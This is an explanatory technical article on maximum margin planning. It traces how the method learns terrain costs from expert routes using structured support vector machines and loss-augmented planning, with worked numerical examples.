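# Loss-augmented planning: how maximum margin planning learns rewards with structured support vector machines

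## What is maximum margin planning, and what problem does it solve?

Maximum margin planning is a method for teaching a robot to choose routes by example. It learns a cost for each kind of terrain from routes that an expert has drawn or driven, so that an ordinary route planner using those costs picks routes like the expert's. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) introduced the method for outdoor mobile robots in *Maximum Margin Planning*. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations.

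The software of such a robot often had two parts. A perception system turned sensor readings into a description of the ground: its height, the obstacles on it, its average colour, and the density of laser returns. A planning system took a map that assigned a cost to every place the robot could be, and computed the lowest-cost path across it. To turn the description into a cost map, somebody had to decide how much cost to assign to a patch of tall grass, for example. The designers usually knew which route they wanted but not which costs would produce it, so they guessed some, watched the robot drive, and guessed again.

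Other groups had the same trouble. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed what a driver trades off on a highway (following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians, lane changes) and admitted that, although they were competent drivers, they could not confidently write down the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* reports that planners for a robotic car typically need similar careful hand-engineering, while demonstrating a few good trajectories is much easier. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, wrote that cost functions were still usually programmed by hand, which took considerable time.

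Since the 1980s, engineers had tried copying the expert's actions directly, without learning costs. The most famous example was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from images of the road ahead. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain why this approach works badly for long routes. The features at the current location would have to encode the distant consequences of each turn, and even a classifier that agrees with the expert at most steps may choose a sequence of moves that never reaches the goal. A planner already handles distant consequences, so it only needs the right costs.

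Maximum margin planning learns the weights from maps on which an expert has drawn the desired path. It starts with provisional weights that turn terrain features into costs. It then lowers the cost of places off the expert's path, which gives other routes an advantage, and runs the planner. If the planner returns a different path from the expert's, the learner raises the cost of the features along the planner's path, lowers the cost of those along the expert's, and tries again. Because of the advantage given to other routes, the expert's path must cost less than each of them by a margin that grows with how much the two paths differ.

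### Maps, features and paths

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over the states, a reward for each state-action pair, and the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Path planning usually uses costs, negative rewards that the planner minimises. (The 2006 paper uses rewards, so some of its signs are reversed.) A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

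When actions have deterministic outcomes, the MDP is a directed graph with states as nodes and actions as edges. Given a start and a goal, a policy is then a path between them. A planner is any algorithm that takes a cost map and returns a minimum-cost path or policy, such as Dijkstra's algorithm or A* on a graph, or value iteration on a general MDP. If several paths tie for the lowest cost, the planner returns one of them.

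A robot must travel from A to E on a map of five cells. It can cut through B, which is half grass, or take a longer road through C and D. Each cell has two features, its length and its share of grass. With weights w = (1, 4), a cell's penalty is its length plus four times its share of grass.

| | A (start) | B | C | D | E (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
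| Cost under w = (1, 4) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits by the path A, B, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two feature rows form the feature matrix F. The bottom row is the vector of visitation counts μ, which records how often a path visits each cell. In general F and μ have an entry for every state-action pair, but here a cell costs the same however the robot leaves it, so one entry per cell is enough. Multiplying gives Fμ = (3, 0.5), which represents three cells of length and half a cell of grass. The cost of the path is therefore wᵀFμ = 1 × 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. Adding up the cost row over the visited cells also gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

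The road through C and D has Fμ = (4, 0) and a cost of 4, so the planner returns the road. With w = (1, 1), the road would still cost 4 but the shortcut would cost 3.5, so the planner would send the robot over the grass.

Nothing much changes when actions have uncertain outcomes. The entries of μ become expected counts, and they obey a conservation law. For every state x′, the expected number of departures equals the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals:

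Σₐ μ(x′, a) = s(x′) + Σₓ,ₐ p(x′ | x, a) μ(x, a)

where s is the starting distribution and p the transition probabilities. The cost of a policy is still wᵀFμ. This linearity carries a good deal of weight in what follows, since it lets a whole route enter the learning problem as a single vector.

### Many costs explain one path

A planner computes a path from a set of weights. Learning the weights from a path is the inverse problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control. The path does not uniquely determine the weights.

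Suppose the expert takes the road through C and D. The short cut costs 3w₁ + 0.5w₂ and the road costs 4w₁, so the road is optimal whenever w₂ is at least 2w₁. The weights (1, 4), (1, 2.5), (1, 100) and (10, 40) all meet this condition. So do the weights (0, 0), because every path then costs zero and is optimal. Ratliff and colleagues give this all-zero case as the standard proof that the problem is ill-posed.

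Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the costs never changes which path is cheapest. Neither does giving each cell an arbitrary height and adding the height gained to the cost of each step, because every path from start to goal then changes by the same total. But the difference between the weights (1, 2.5) and (1, 100) matters, even though they agree completely about the demonstration. On a new map where one cell of solid grass would save ten cells of road, the road costs 10 under both, while the grass costs 3.5 under the first weights and 101 under the second. The robot would therefore cross the grass under the first weights and take the road under the second.

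Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, crediting a 1998 observation by Stuart Russell, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Watching the expert more closely in the same surroundings therefore does not help, and a learner needs some further principle for choosing among the candidate rewards.

### Two earlier answers

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. For a finite MDP, these rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which require that in each state no other action leads to higher expected future reward than the expert's action. A zero reward satisfies all of them for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that separate the expert's policy as sharply as possible from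 other policies, and found such a reward by linear programming. They described this preference as a heuristic, which seems right, because nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that the true reward separates policies sharply.

Abbeel and Ng mostly sidestepped the question. They assumed that the expert is trying to optimise some reward linear in known features, and observed that a learner can do well by that reward without ever finding it. Let μ_E be the expert's visitation counts and μ the learner's. If the feature totals Fμ_E and Fμ lie within a distance ε of each other, then for any weights of length at most 1,

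|wᵀFμ_E − wᵀFμ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Fμ_E − Fμ‖ ≤ ε.

So the learner performs within ε of the expert whichever of these weights the expert has. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The algorithm returns a collection of policies. A person may pick one, or the robot may mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run.

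Ratliff and colleagues argue in *Learning to Search* that matching feature totals is too strict a requirement and still leaves the robot's behavior ambiguous. Real experts are rarely optimal in the simplified MDP that the robot uses, so there is almost never an optimal policy with the expert's totals. Infinitely many mixtures of policies can also share those totals while behaving quite differently. Ratliff and colleagues had a competing method to offer, but Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) make the same point about ambiguity in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey co-written by both Abbeel and Bagnell.

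### A more modest aim

In their 2006 paper, Ratliff and colleagues instead wanted to reproduce behaviour, and declared themselves "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". The expert might be a person sketching lines on a satellite photograph with no cost function in mind. The cost map is then a way to get the planner to draw similar lines.

The training examples in "Maximum Margin Planning" come from several maps, each with its own features, start and goal. The learner must find a single vector w that works for all of them and for maps it has never seen. The paper compares the difference between its approach and feature matching to the difference between generative learning, which models how the data arose, and discriminative learning, which only learns to predict the right output.

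Textbooks tend to blur the difference between maximum margin planning and inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents maximum margin planning as a form of inverse reinforcement learning that generalises Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The algebra is similar, but the book's version requires the expert to beat only the policies found so far, while the 2006 formulation requires the expert to beat every policy in the MDP. The method's inventors were also careful not to assume that the learned costs are the expert's own values.

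Even if the learner doesn't try to recover the true cost, it must still choose some w, and zero is still an option. Maximum margin planning resolves this ambiguity with an idea from the support vector machine.

### Margins, slack and the hinge loss

A binary support vector machine learns to sort points into two classes. Each training point is a feature vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of wᵀxᵢ (omitting a constant offset that most versions include). If some boundary separates the classes, infinitely many others usually do too. Training finds the one farthest from the nearest training points.

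A support vector machine requires more than the correct sign: every point must have a score yᵢwᵀxᵢ of at least 1. Among the weights that meet this constraint, it uses the ones that minimise ½‖w‖². A point that scores exactly 1 lies at a distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so smaller weights mean a wider gap, or margin. The constraint also fixes the scale of w and rules out zero weights, which would give every point a score of 0.

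Real data often contain points that no boundary can accommodate. The machine therefore allows each point a slack ζᵢ ≥ 0, relaxes the demand to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 − ζᵢ, and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ

where the constant C sets the price of a violation. At the optimum no slack is larger than it has to be, so ζᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢwᵀxᵢ). This quantity is the hinge loss. A point on the correct side with a score of 1.7 incurs no loss. One that is correct but too close to the boundary, at 0.4, incurs 0.6, and one on the wrong side, at −0.5, incurs 1.5.

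Slack matters because experts make mistakes in their demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues note that the margin problem of Abbeel and Ng may return zero weights and a zero margin if no weights make the expert better than all the alternatives. With slack, the learner can accept a violation on one bad example and still learn from the others.

In the five-cell example, subtracting the road's feature totals from those of the short cut gives (3, 0.5) − (4, 0) = (−1, 0.5). If we treat this difference as a training point with label +1, the short cut must cost at least 1 more than the road. The smallest weights that satisfy this constraint are (−0.8, 0.4). They reproduce the demonstration, but they are absurd because each cell the robot crosses lowers the path's cost by 0.8, so the robot could reduce its total cost by driving in circles where the map allows it. If negative weights are not allowed,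 the answer becomes (0, 2), which gives distance no cost. One demonstration and a preference for small weights are enough to determine a specific cost function, but getting a sensible one takes more examples or constraints that the designer imposes.

The five-cell map also leaves out two complications, because it has only one alternative to the expert's path. A grid of 20 by 20 cells has more than 35 billion paths from corner to corner even if the robot can only move right and down, which is far too many to list as training points. Some paths are also worse than others. Clipping the verge is a smaller mistake than driving through a building, but a binary support vector machine would require the same lead of 1 over both. Maximum margin planning requires a larger lead over worse paths, an idea it takes from structured prediction, the study of outputs made of many interdependent parts. It uses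 the planner to search through the billions of paths.

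## What do structured SVMs and max-margin Markov networks contribute?

Between 2003 and 2005, two groups extended the support vector machine to structured outputs such as label sequences and parse trees. Each found a way to train it without listing every wrong output. Both methods are easiest to follow using one example, reading a handwritten word.

### Reading a whole word at once

A program receives images of the letters in a word, already separated, and must name each letter. It could classify each image alone, but a scrawled t looks much like an l. The neighbouring letters often settle the matter, since "th" is common in English and "lh" is rare. The program therefore assigns a cost to each possible letter at each position, based on the image, and another cost to each pair of neighbouring letters. It returns the reading with the lowest total. (The original papers maximise a score, which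 is a negative cost.)

Suppose the word is "the", and the program has two candidate letters for each position. The letter penalties are 2 for t and 1 for l in the first position, 1 for h and 2 for b in the second, and 1 for e and 2 for c in the third. The penalties for adjacent pairs are 0 for "th", "he" and "be", 0.5 for "lb", and 2 for "lh", "tb", "hc" and "bc". If the program considers only the letter penalties, "lhe" has the lowest total. With the pair penalties included, the totals are 5 for "lhe", 4.5 for "lbe" and 4 for "the", so the program reads the word correctly.

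Each letter cost is a weighted sum of pixels, and each pair has its own weight. The total cost of reading the images x as the word y is therefore wᵀf(x, y), where f adds up the features of all the letters and pairs. The cost of a path, wᵀFμ, has the same form.

An eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible readings, about 209 billion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best-scoring one without listing them all. It works from left to right, and at each position it keeps, for each letter of the alphabet, only the best-scoring reading so far that ends in that letter. For eight letters, it considers only 7 × 26² = 4,732 pairs of neighbouring letters.

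Training is harder because a multiclass support vector machine requires the right class to score higher than every other class. If each whole word is a class, every training word adds one constraint for each wrong reading, so 600 training words of eight letters give about 125 trillion constraints. As with paths, a fixed margin of 1 would also treat a reading with one wrong letter the same as one with eight.

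### A margin that grows with the number of errors

*Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, 2003) solved both problems. A Markov network is a graph with a node for each label and an edge between any two labels that interact directly. For a word, the graph is a chain of letters.

Let Lᵢ(y) be the number of wrong letters when the program reads training word i as y, which is the Hamming loss. Let mᵢ(y) be the lead of the correct reading, meaning the cost of y minus the cost of the correct reading. Taskar and colleagues required the lead to grow in proportion to the number of wrong letters. With slack for imperfect data, the training problem is to minimise

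½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to mᵢ(y) ≥ Lᵢ(y) − ζᵢ for every training word i and every reading y.

In the example, "lhe" has one wrong letter and trails "the" by 1, which is just enough. "lbe" has two wrong letters and trails by only 0.5, so it falls short by 1.5. The program already reads the word correctly, but training will still raise the cost of "lbe".

This is a quadratic program with an astronomical number of constraints. Every such program has an equivalent dual problem with one variable per constraint, here αᵢ(y) for each reading y of each word i. The variables are non-negative and sum to C for each word, and the dual problem is to maximise

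Σᵢ Σ_y αᵢ(y) Lᵢ(y) − ½‖Σᵢ Σ_y αᵢ(y) [f(xᵢ, y) − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)]‖²

where yᵢ is the correct reading. There are still billions of variables per word. But because they are non-negative and have a fixed sum, they behave like a probability distribution over readings once divided by C. The dual then depends on that distribution only through two averages, the average number of wrong letters and the average features.

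These averages depend only on the probability of each letter at each position and of each pair of letters at neighbouring positions. Suppose the distribution gives "the" probability 0.5, "lbe" 0.3 and "lhe" 0.2. Averaging over whole words gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 wrong letters. Adding the probabilities of a wrong letter at each position gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8.

Taskar and colleagues therefore replaced the α variables with these marginals, one set for the nodes of the graph and one for its edges. An eight-letter word needs 8 × 26 = 208 node marginals and 4,732 edge marginals in place of 209 billion variables. The marginals have to agree with each other. If μ(a, b) belongs to the pair of letters a and b at neighbouring positions, and μ(b) to the letter b alone, then

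Σₐ μ(a, b) = μ(b).

On a chain, or any other graph without loops, these conditions guarantee that some real distribution has the given marginals, so the small problem yields exactly the same weights as the huge one. (In planning, the visitation counts take the place of the marginals, and the conservation law takes the place of these conditions.)

The step works only if the features and the loss both split into terms for the nodes and edges of the graph. A graph with loops needs extra variables for larger groups of labels, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the groups. If the groups are too large, a relaxed problem that ignores the loops can replace the original, but it lacks the guarantee.

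Another advantage of the dual is that it uses the features only through dot products, so a kernel can represent a very large set of features, such as all products of two or three pixels, without listing them. But even the reduced problem was too large for standard solvers, so Taskar and colleagues wrote one that shifts weight between two readings at a time. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich complained in *Optical Character Recognition* that this solver and its successors used a prohibitive amount of memory because they worked in the dual. Ratliff and his colleagues instead trained on the same task with subgradients, as they did in maximum margin planning.

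### How the error scales with the length of the word

Taskar and colleagues also bounded the error on new words. Let n be the number of training words, T the number of letters in a word, k the size of the alphabet, q the largest number of neighbours of any node, and R a limit on the length of the feature vector of an edge. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected share of wrong letters is at most

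(training error at margin γ) + √( (K/n) · [ (R²‖w‖²q²/γ²)(ln n + ln T + ln q + ln k) + ln(1/δ) ] )

for some constant K. The training error in this formula is pessimistic. It is the worst error that could result if somebody shifted the cost of every reading by up to γ for each of its wrong letters. A large γ makes this term larger and the square root smaller.

The bound depends on the word length T only through its logarithm. Going from 8 letters to 80 raises ln T from 2.1 to 4.4, while an earlier bound by Michael Collins grew in proportion to T. For any method that predicts long outputs, this means the number of training examples does not have to grow in proportion to the length of the output. The theorem gives no value for K, so it describes how the error scales but cannot predict an error rate. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give later bounds that improve on this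 one by logarithmic terms.

### The handwriting experiment

Taskar and colleagues tested the method on about 6,100 words handwritten by 150 people, from a collection Rob Kassel made at MIT. The words averaged about eight letters, and each letter was an image of 16 by 8 black or white pixels. The data were tidier than ordinary handwriting. The accompanying page, *OCR dataset*, describes them as a "clean" subset, with each word's initial capital letter removed.

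In each of the experiment's ten folds, the models trained on about 600 words and were tested on the other 5,500 or so, which reverses the usual proportions and makes the task harder. Logistic regression and ordinary support vector machines classified each letter separately. The max-margin Markov network and the conditional random field, a probabilistic model trained to maximise the likelihood of the correct labels, also used pairs of neighbouring letters.

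With the same plain pixel features, the max-margin network made 16% fewer errors than the conditional random field. With a cubic kernel, it made 45% fewer errors than the conditional random field and about 33% fewer than the best of the other methods. If the conditional random field misread 20 of every 100 letters, the max-margin network would misread about 17 with plain features and 11 with the cubic kernel.

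Only the 16% gain is due to the margin alone, because in that comparison the two models used the same information. The rest of the gain comes from the kernel, which Taskar and colleagues considered infeasible for the conditional random field. Reading letters jointly helped about as much as the kernel did, since the max-margin network with plain pixels did about as well as a letter-by-letter support vector machine with a cubic kernel.

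Another test, on a graph with loops, was to label the web pages of four computer science departments as course, student, faculty and so on. Each hyperlink was an edge in the graph. The programs trained on three departments and labelled the fourth. Using the relaxed problem, the max-margin network made 40% fewer errors than a probabilistic model with the same features, so losing the guarantee evidently did little harm in this test.

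### Two ways to use any loss

The Hamming loss suits handwriting, but other tasks have their own measures of error. Researchers usually grade a parse tree, for example, by its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the parser finds. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, extended the support vector machine to any task loss Lᵢ(y) that is zero for the correct output and positive for the rest. The result is the structured support vector machine. They described two ways to build the loss into the constraints:

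- Margin rescaling: mᵢ(y) ≥ Lᵢ(y) − ζᵢ
- Slack rescaling: mᵢ(y) ≥ 1 − ζᵢ / Lᵢ(y)

Margin rescaling generalises the constraint of Taskar and colleagues, and with the Hamming loss it is identical to it. Slack rescaling requires a lead of 1 over every wrong output but makes a violation more expensive if the output is worse. For given weights, the smallest slack that meets all the constraints is

- for margin rescaling, ζᵢ = max over all y of [Lᵢ(y) − mᵢ(y)]
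- for slack rescaling, ζᵢ = max over wrong y of Lᵢ(y)(1 − mᵢ(y)), or 0 if that is negative.

The reading "lbe" has a loss of 2 and trails the correct reading by 0.5. Its penalty is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 under margin rescaling and 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 under slack rescaling. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu explain that margin rescaling moves the point where the hinge loss reaches zero, while slack rescaling changes how steeply it falls.

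In both versions, minimising the slack makes sense because it is at least as large as the task loss. If the program predicts the correct output, the task loss is zero, and the slack is never negative. If it predicts a wrong output ŷ, then ŷ costs no more than the correct one, so mᵢ(ŷ) ≤ 0. Lᵢ(ŷ) − mᵢ(ŷ) and Lᵢ(ŷ)(1 − mᵢ(ŷ)) are therefore both at least Lᵢ(ŷ). The slack is a maximum over all wrong outputs, so it is also at least Lᵢ(ŷ). The mean slack is thus an upper bound on the mean task loss of the training set. The task loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever the prediction changes, whereas the slack is a convex function of the weights.

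Tsochantaridis and colleagues saw advantages in slack rescaling, which is unaffected by the units of the loss and ignores wrong outputs that already score far enough below the correct one. Their experiments did not show a clear difference between it and margin rescaling. They trained parsers on 4,098 short sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 163 others. A standard probabilistic grammar reached an F1 score of 86.0, and a support vector machine that treated all wrong trees alike reached 86.2. Building the F1 score into the loss raised the result to 88.5 with slack rescaling and 88.4 with margin rescaling. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more than the rescaling method.

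In *Comparisons of Sequence Labeling Algorithms and Extensions*, Nguyen and Guo later compared six methods for labelling sequences and found that structured support vector machines did best, ahead of max-margin Markov networks. That ranking calls for some caution because the two methods minimise the same function when they use margin rescaling and the Hamming loss. Any gap between them in that case must come from the software, features or tuning.

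### Adding one constraint at a time

The marginals of Taskar and colleagues require a loss that splits over the graph. For other losses, Tsochantaridis and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which keeps a short working list of constraints and ignores the rest until they matter:

1. Start with an empty list, which makes all the weights zero.
2. For each training example, search for the output that violates its constraint the most under the current weights.
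3. If the violation exceeds the example's current slack by more than a tolerance ε, add that constraint to the list and solve the quadratic program again using only the listed constraints.
4. Stop when a full pass through the examples adds nothing.

At that point no constraint is violated by more than ε beyond its slack, including the billions that the algorithm never wrote down.

The list stays short because every new constraint makes a real difference. Each one is violated by more than ε when it joins, so adding it raises the optimal value of the listed problem by at least a fixed amount. That value also has a ceiling, since zero weights with enough slack satisfy every constraint at a known price. If n is the number of examples, L̄ the largest possible loss and R̄ the largest distance between the features of a correct and a wrong output, then margin rescaling adds at most

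max( 2nL̄/ε, 8CL̄R̄²/ε² )

constraints. (Here the objective uses the average slack, so C/n replaces C.) The number of possible outputs does not appear. Longer outputs do raise the limit, through L̄ and R̄, but only polynomially. For slack rescaling the second term contains L̄³ in place of L̄, so if the largest loss is 8, that term is 64 times as large. In the parsing experiment the final lists held 7,000 to 8,000 constraints, roughly two for each training sentence.

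Joachims and colleagues later made the algorithm much faster by combining the worst outputs of all the examples into a single constraint per pass, so the limit on the number of passes no longer depends on the number of examples. Training a part-of-speech tagger on 35,531 sentences took 0.9 hours of processor time, down from 177. A parser's training time fell less, from 8.5 hours to 2.9, because the new algorithm spent 98% of its time searching for the worst trees. The approach is therefore practical only if the search in step 2 is fast. Subgradient training needs the same search but keeps no list.

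### Why margin rescaling became the usual choice

Under margin rescaling, the search maximises Lᵢ(y) − mᵢ(y). The cost of the correct output is the same for every y, so this amounts to finding the output with the lowest value of

wᵀf(xᵢ, y) − Lᵢ(y).

For handwriting, both terms are sums over the letters, so the program can subtract 1 from the cost of every wrong letter at each position and run the Viterbi algorithm as usual. In the example, the cost of l falls from 1 to 0, and the costs of b and c fall from 2 to 1. The word "lbe" now has a cost of 2.5 while "the" still has a cost of 4, so the search returns "lbe", and the difference of 1.5 is the slack. The program that makes predictions can therefore also find the worst violation, provided that the loss splits into parts no larger than those of the features.

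*Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (Choi, Meshi and Srebro, 2016) points out that slack rescaling instead maximises the product Lᵢ(y)(1 − mᵢ(y)), which does not split into parts even when both of its factors do. The Viterbi algorithm can keep only the best-scoring beginning of a word because the best ending does not depend on which beginning it kept. With a product, the best ending does depend on the beginning, since the effect of one more wrong letter varies with the score of the rest of the word.

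*Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (2018) reports that margin rescaling is much more common in practice than slack rescaling, and *Learning latent variable structured prediction models with Gaussian perturbations* (2018) gives the reason that slack rescaling requires a harder search.

### What slack rescaling costs and gains

Several groups tried to reduce the computation that slack rescaling requires. Sarawagi and Gupta (2008), in *Accurate Max-Margin Training for Structured Output Spaces*, reused the search from margin rescaling. They multiplied the loss by a factor λ, ran the search for various values of λ, and kept the best output they found. This can miss the best output. Suppose three outputs have losses of 0.1, 5 and 10, and their values of 1 − mᵢ(y) are 10, 5 and 0.1. The second output has the largest product, 25, while the other two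 have products of 1. But for every value of λ, one of the other two has a larger weighted sum, so the search never returns the second. Choi and colleagues proved that no method restricted to such searches can guarantee even an approximate answer. They added linear constraints to the search, which makes it exact. In the worst case their method needs at least as many searches as there are outputs, though on one set of data it averaged fewer than four.

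*Efficient Algorithms for Exact Inference in Sequence Labeling SVMs* (Bauer, Görnitz and colleagues, 2014) presents an exact search method for slack rescaling on sequences, which works with the Hamming loss and any function of it. The method extends the Viterbi algorithm to count the errors so far and store the best partial labeling for each count. Its running time grows with the square of the sequence length, while that of margin rescaling grows linearly. At a length of 2,000, one search took about a minute, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for margin rescaling. On artificial data that imitated gene finding, slack rescaling was at most 0.7 percentage points more accurate, and only when the data were very noisy.

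Other comparisons on real data gave mixed results:

| Task | Measure | Margin rescaling | Slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of citations (Sarawagi and Gupta) | Words wrong, % | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Labelling parts of postal addresses (Sarawagi and Gupta) | Words wrong, % | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Finding names in news (Sarawagi and Gupta) | Words wrong, % | 2.89 | 2.95 |
| Yeast data with 14 labels (Choi and colleagues) | Accuracy, % | 54.5 | 54.0 |
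| News topics (Choi and colleagues) | Accuracy, % | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| Wikipedia categories (Choi and colleagues) | Accuracy, % | 33.3 | 38.0 |

Slack rescaling clearly helps on citations, addresses and Wikipedia categories but makes little difference elsewhere, so the common claim that it is more accurate holds only for some tasks.

Sarawagi and Gupta explained the pattern by arguing that margin rescaling does badly when the features tie together larger groups of labels than the loss does. Citations fit this account, since the loss counts single words but the features of neighbouring pairs are essential. Without those features, the F1 score for extracting whole fields fell from 75 to 44 under margin rescaling. For names in the news, where margin rescaling had done as well as slack rescaling, it fell only from 84.7 to 81.

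In dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, the features and the loss both split word by word. The words affect each other only because the links must form a tree. Sarawagi and Gupta could not run slack rescaling on this task, but they compared margin rescaling with their own method, which gives each possible error its own slack. That method had done better on citations and addresses, but it did no better overall on parsing. Its error rates were 12.5% on Danish, 16.9% on Dutch and 12.8% on Swedish, against 12.4%, 16.3% and 12.9% for margin rescaling.

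Path planning has the same structure as dependency parsing. The features and the loss are both sums over state-action pairs, and the only constraint linking the pairs is that they must form a connected path. If Sarawagi and Gupta are right, a planner should lose little accuracy by using margin rescaling, although they did not test any planners.

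## How does a planner take the place of combinatorial inference?

A structured support vector machine needs a feature vector for each output and a fast way to find the output that most violates its margin. Path planning already had the feature totals Fμ and a fast way to find the optimal path. Maximum margin planning only had to express the margin in a form that an unmodified planner could check.

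### From words to paths

Each ingredient of the handwriting problem has a counterpart on a map:

| Ingredient | Handwriting | Path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images of the letters | A map with features F, a start and a goal |
| Output | A word y | A path or policy μ |
| Joint features | f(x, y) | Fμ |
| Consistency of the parts | Marginals of neighbouring letters agree | Departures from each state match arrivals |
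| Inference | Viterbi algorithm | Planner |
| Hamming loss | Number of wrong letters | lᵀμ, the number of visits off the expert's path |

The loss field l has one entry for every state-action pair. For the Hamming loss, the entry is 0 on the expert's path and 1 everywhere else. The analogy with words is inexact because paths vary in length, whereas a word has a fixed number of letters, so every wrong letter replaces a right one. This loss counts the cells a path visits outside the expert's path, but not the expert's cells that it misses. A path that skipped some of the expert's cells without entering any others would therefore have a loss of zero.

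For MDPs with uncertain outcomes, Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising actions that differ from the expert's in states the expert reaches, or penalising entry into states the expert avoids. Any loss that adds up over visits will work. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues instead counts the states in which two policies choose different actions. Taken literally, that count does not have the form lᵀμ, because it includes states the robot never visits. It still works in the textbook's version, which compares the expert with a short list of known policies. A planner can search with such a loss only if each disagreement counts once per visit.

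The vector μ must also match exactly how the planner computes a path's cost. Some planners average the cost over a window of cells around the robot to allow for its width. Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Learning to Search* that each visit must then count towards every cell in the window. If the planner uses the highest cost in the window instead of the average, the cost of a path is no longer linear in the weights, and the training problem is no longer convex. In interpolated A*, a variant whose paths can cross a cell at any angle, the count for each cell is the distance travelled inside it, which can be up to √2.

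### A toy map with three paths

A robot that can only move forward has three routes to its goal. The expert drives over four road cells. Path B crosses two mud cells and meets the expert's path only at the goal, which is a road cell. Path C shares the expert's first cell, then detours over five other road cells to the goal. The counts below leave out the start cell, which every path uses.

| Path | Road cells | Mud cells | Hamming loss |
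|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Maximum margin planning requires the expert's path to cost less than every other path by at least that path's loss. For training map i, with expert's path μᵢ and loss field lᵢ, the constraint is

wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ for every path μ.

If a road cell costs r and a mud cell costs m, the two alternatives on the toy map give

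- path B: 4r ≤ r + 2m − 2, or 2m ≥ 3r + 2
- path C: 4r ≤ 7r − 5, or r ≥ 5/3.

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are r = 5/3 and m = 3.5. Path C determines r, because its three extra road cells must add at least 5 to the cost of the expert's path. Path B then determines m. It has three fewer road cells than the expert's path, which lowers its cost by 5, but it must still cost at least 2 more, so its two mud cells must cost at least 7 together. The expert's path, path B and path C cost 6.67, 8.67 and 11.67 respectively.

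Without path C, the smallest weights would be about −0.46 for road and 0.31 for mud, so the robot would gain by driving further on road. In the five-cell example, the designer had to rule out negative weights by hand. Here, path C, a longer road that the expert declined, largely rules them out.

The expert's choice shows only that mud costs at least 1.5 times as much as road. The ratio of 2.1 comes from the sizes of the margins, so it would change with the loss. On a new map, a robot with these weights would drive over two extra road cells to avoid one cell of mud, but not three.

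### The one path that matters

Three paths are easy to check one by one, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the size of the map. As with words, it is enough to check the one with the smallest right side, which belongs to the path

μ* = arg min over μ of (wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ)μ.

This is an ordinary planning problem. The vector wᵀFᵢ is the cost map, and lᵢ is another map of the same shape. In loss-augmented planning, the program subtracts lᵢ from wᵀFᵢ cell by cell and passes the result to the planner. The planner's code doesn't change, because the subtraction happens before it runs.

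Suppose the current weights are r = 1 and m = 2. The paths then cost 4, 5 and 7, so the planner already returns the expert's path. On the loss-augmented map, the expert's road cells still cost 1, but the other road cells cost 0 and mud costs 1. The totals become 4 for the expert's path, 3 for path B and 2 for path C. One call to the planner therefore returns path C, the worst violation, and the difference between its total and the expert's gives the size of the violation, 2. This matches the original costs, where the expert's path beats path C by 3 instead of the required 5.

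In a summary in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues say that the method covers any planner that minimises a cost over paths. Later work supports this. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) writes the search as a single call to Dijkstra's algorithm from the trip's origin to its destination, with the margin added to the rewards. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) uses a planner that minimises a weighted sum of sub-costs, and treats the task loss as another sub-cost. Approaching the method from language processing, Daumé (2010) presented it in a tutorial as the objective of a max-margin Markov network, with A* run on the augmented cost map to compute the visitation counts.

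### Small weights, slack and the hinge loss

The margins mean little unless the size of the weights is limited. With r = 1 and m = 1.6, the expert's path costs 4 and path B costs 4.2, a lead of only 0.2. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the lead to 2, which satisfies the constraint, but the robot behaves the same on every map. The learner therefore finds the smallest weights that meet the margins.

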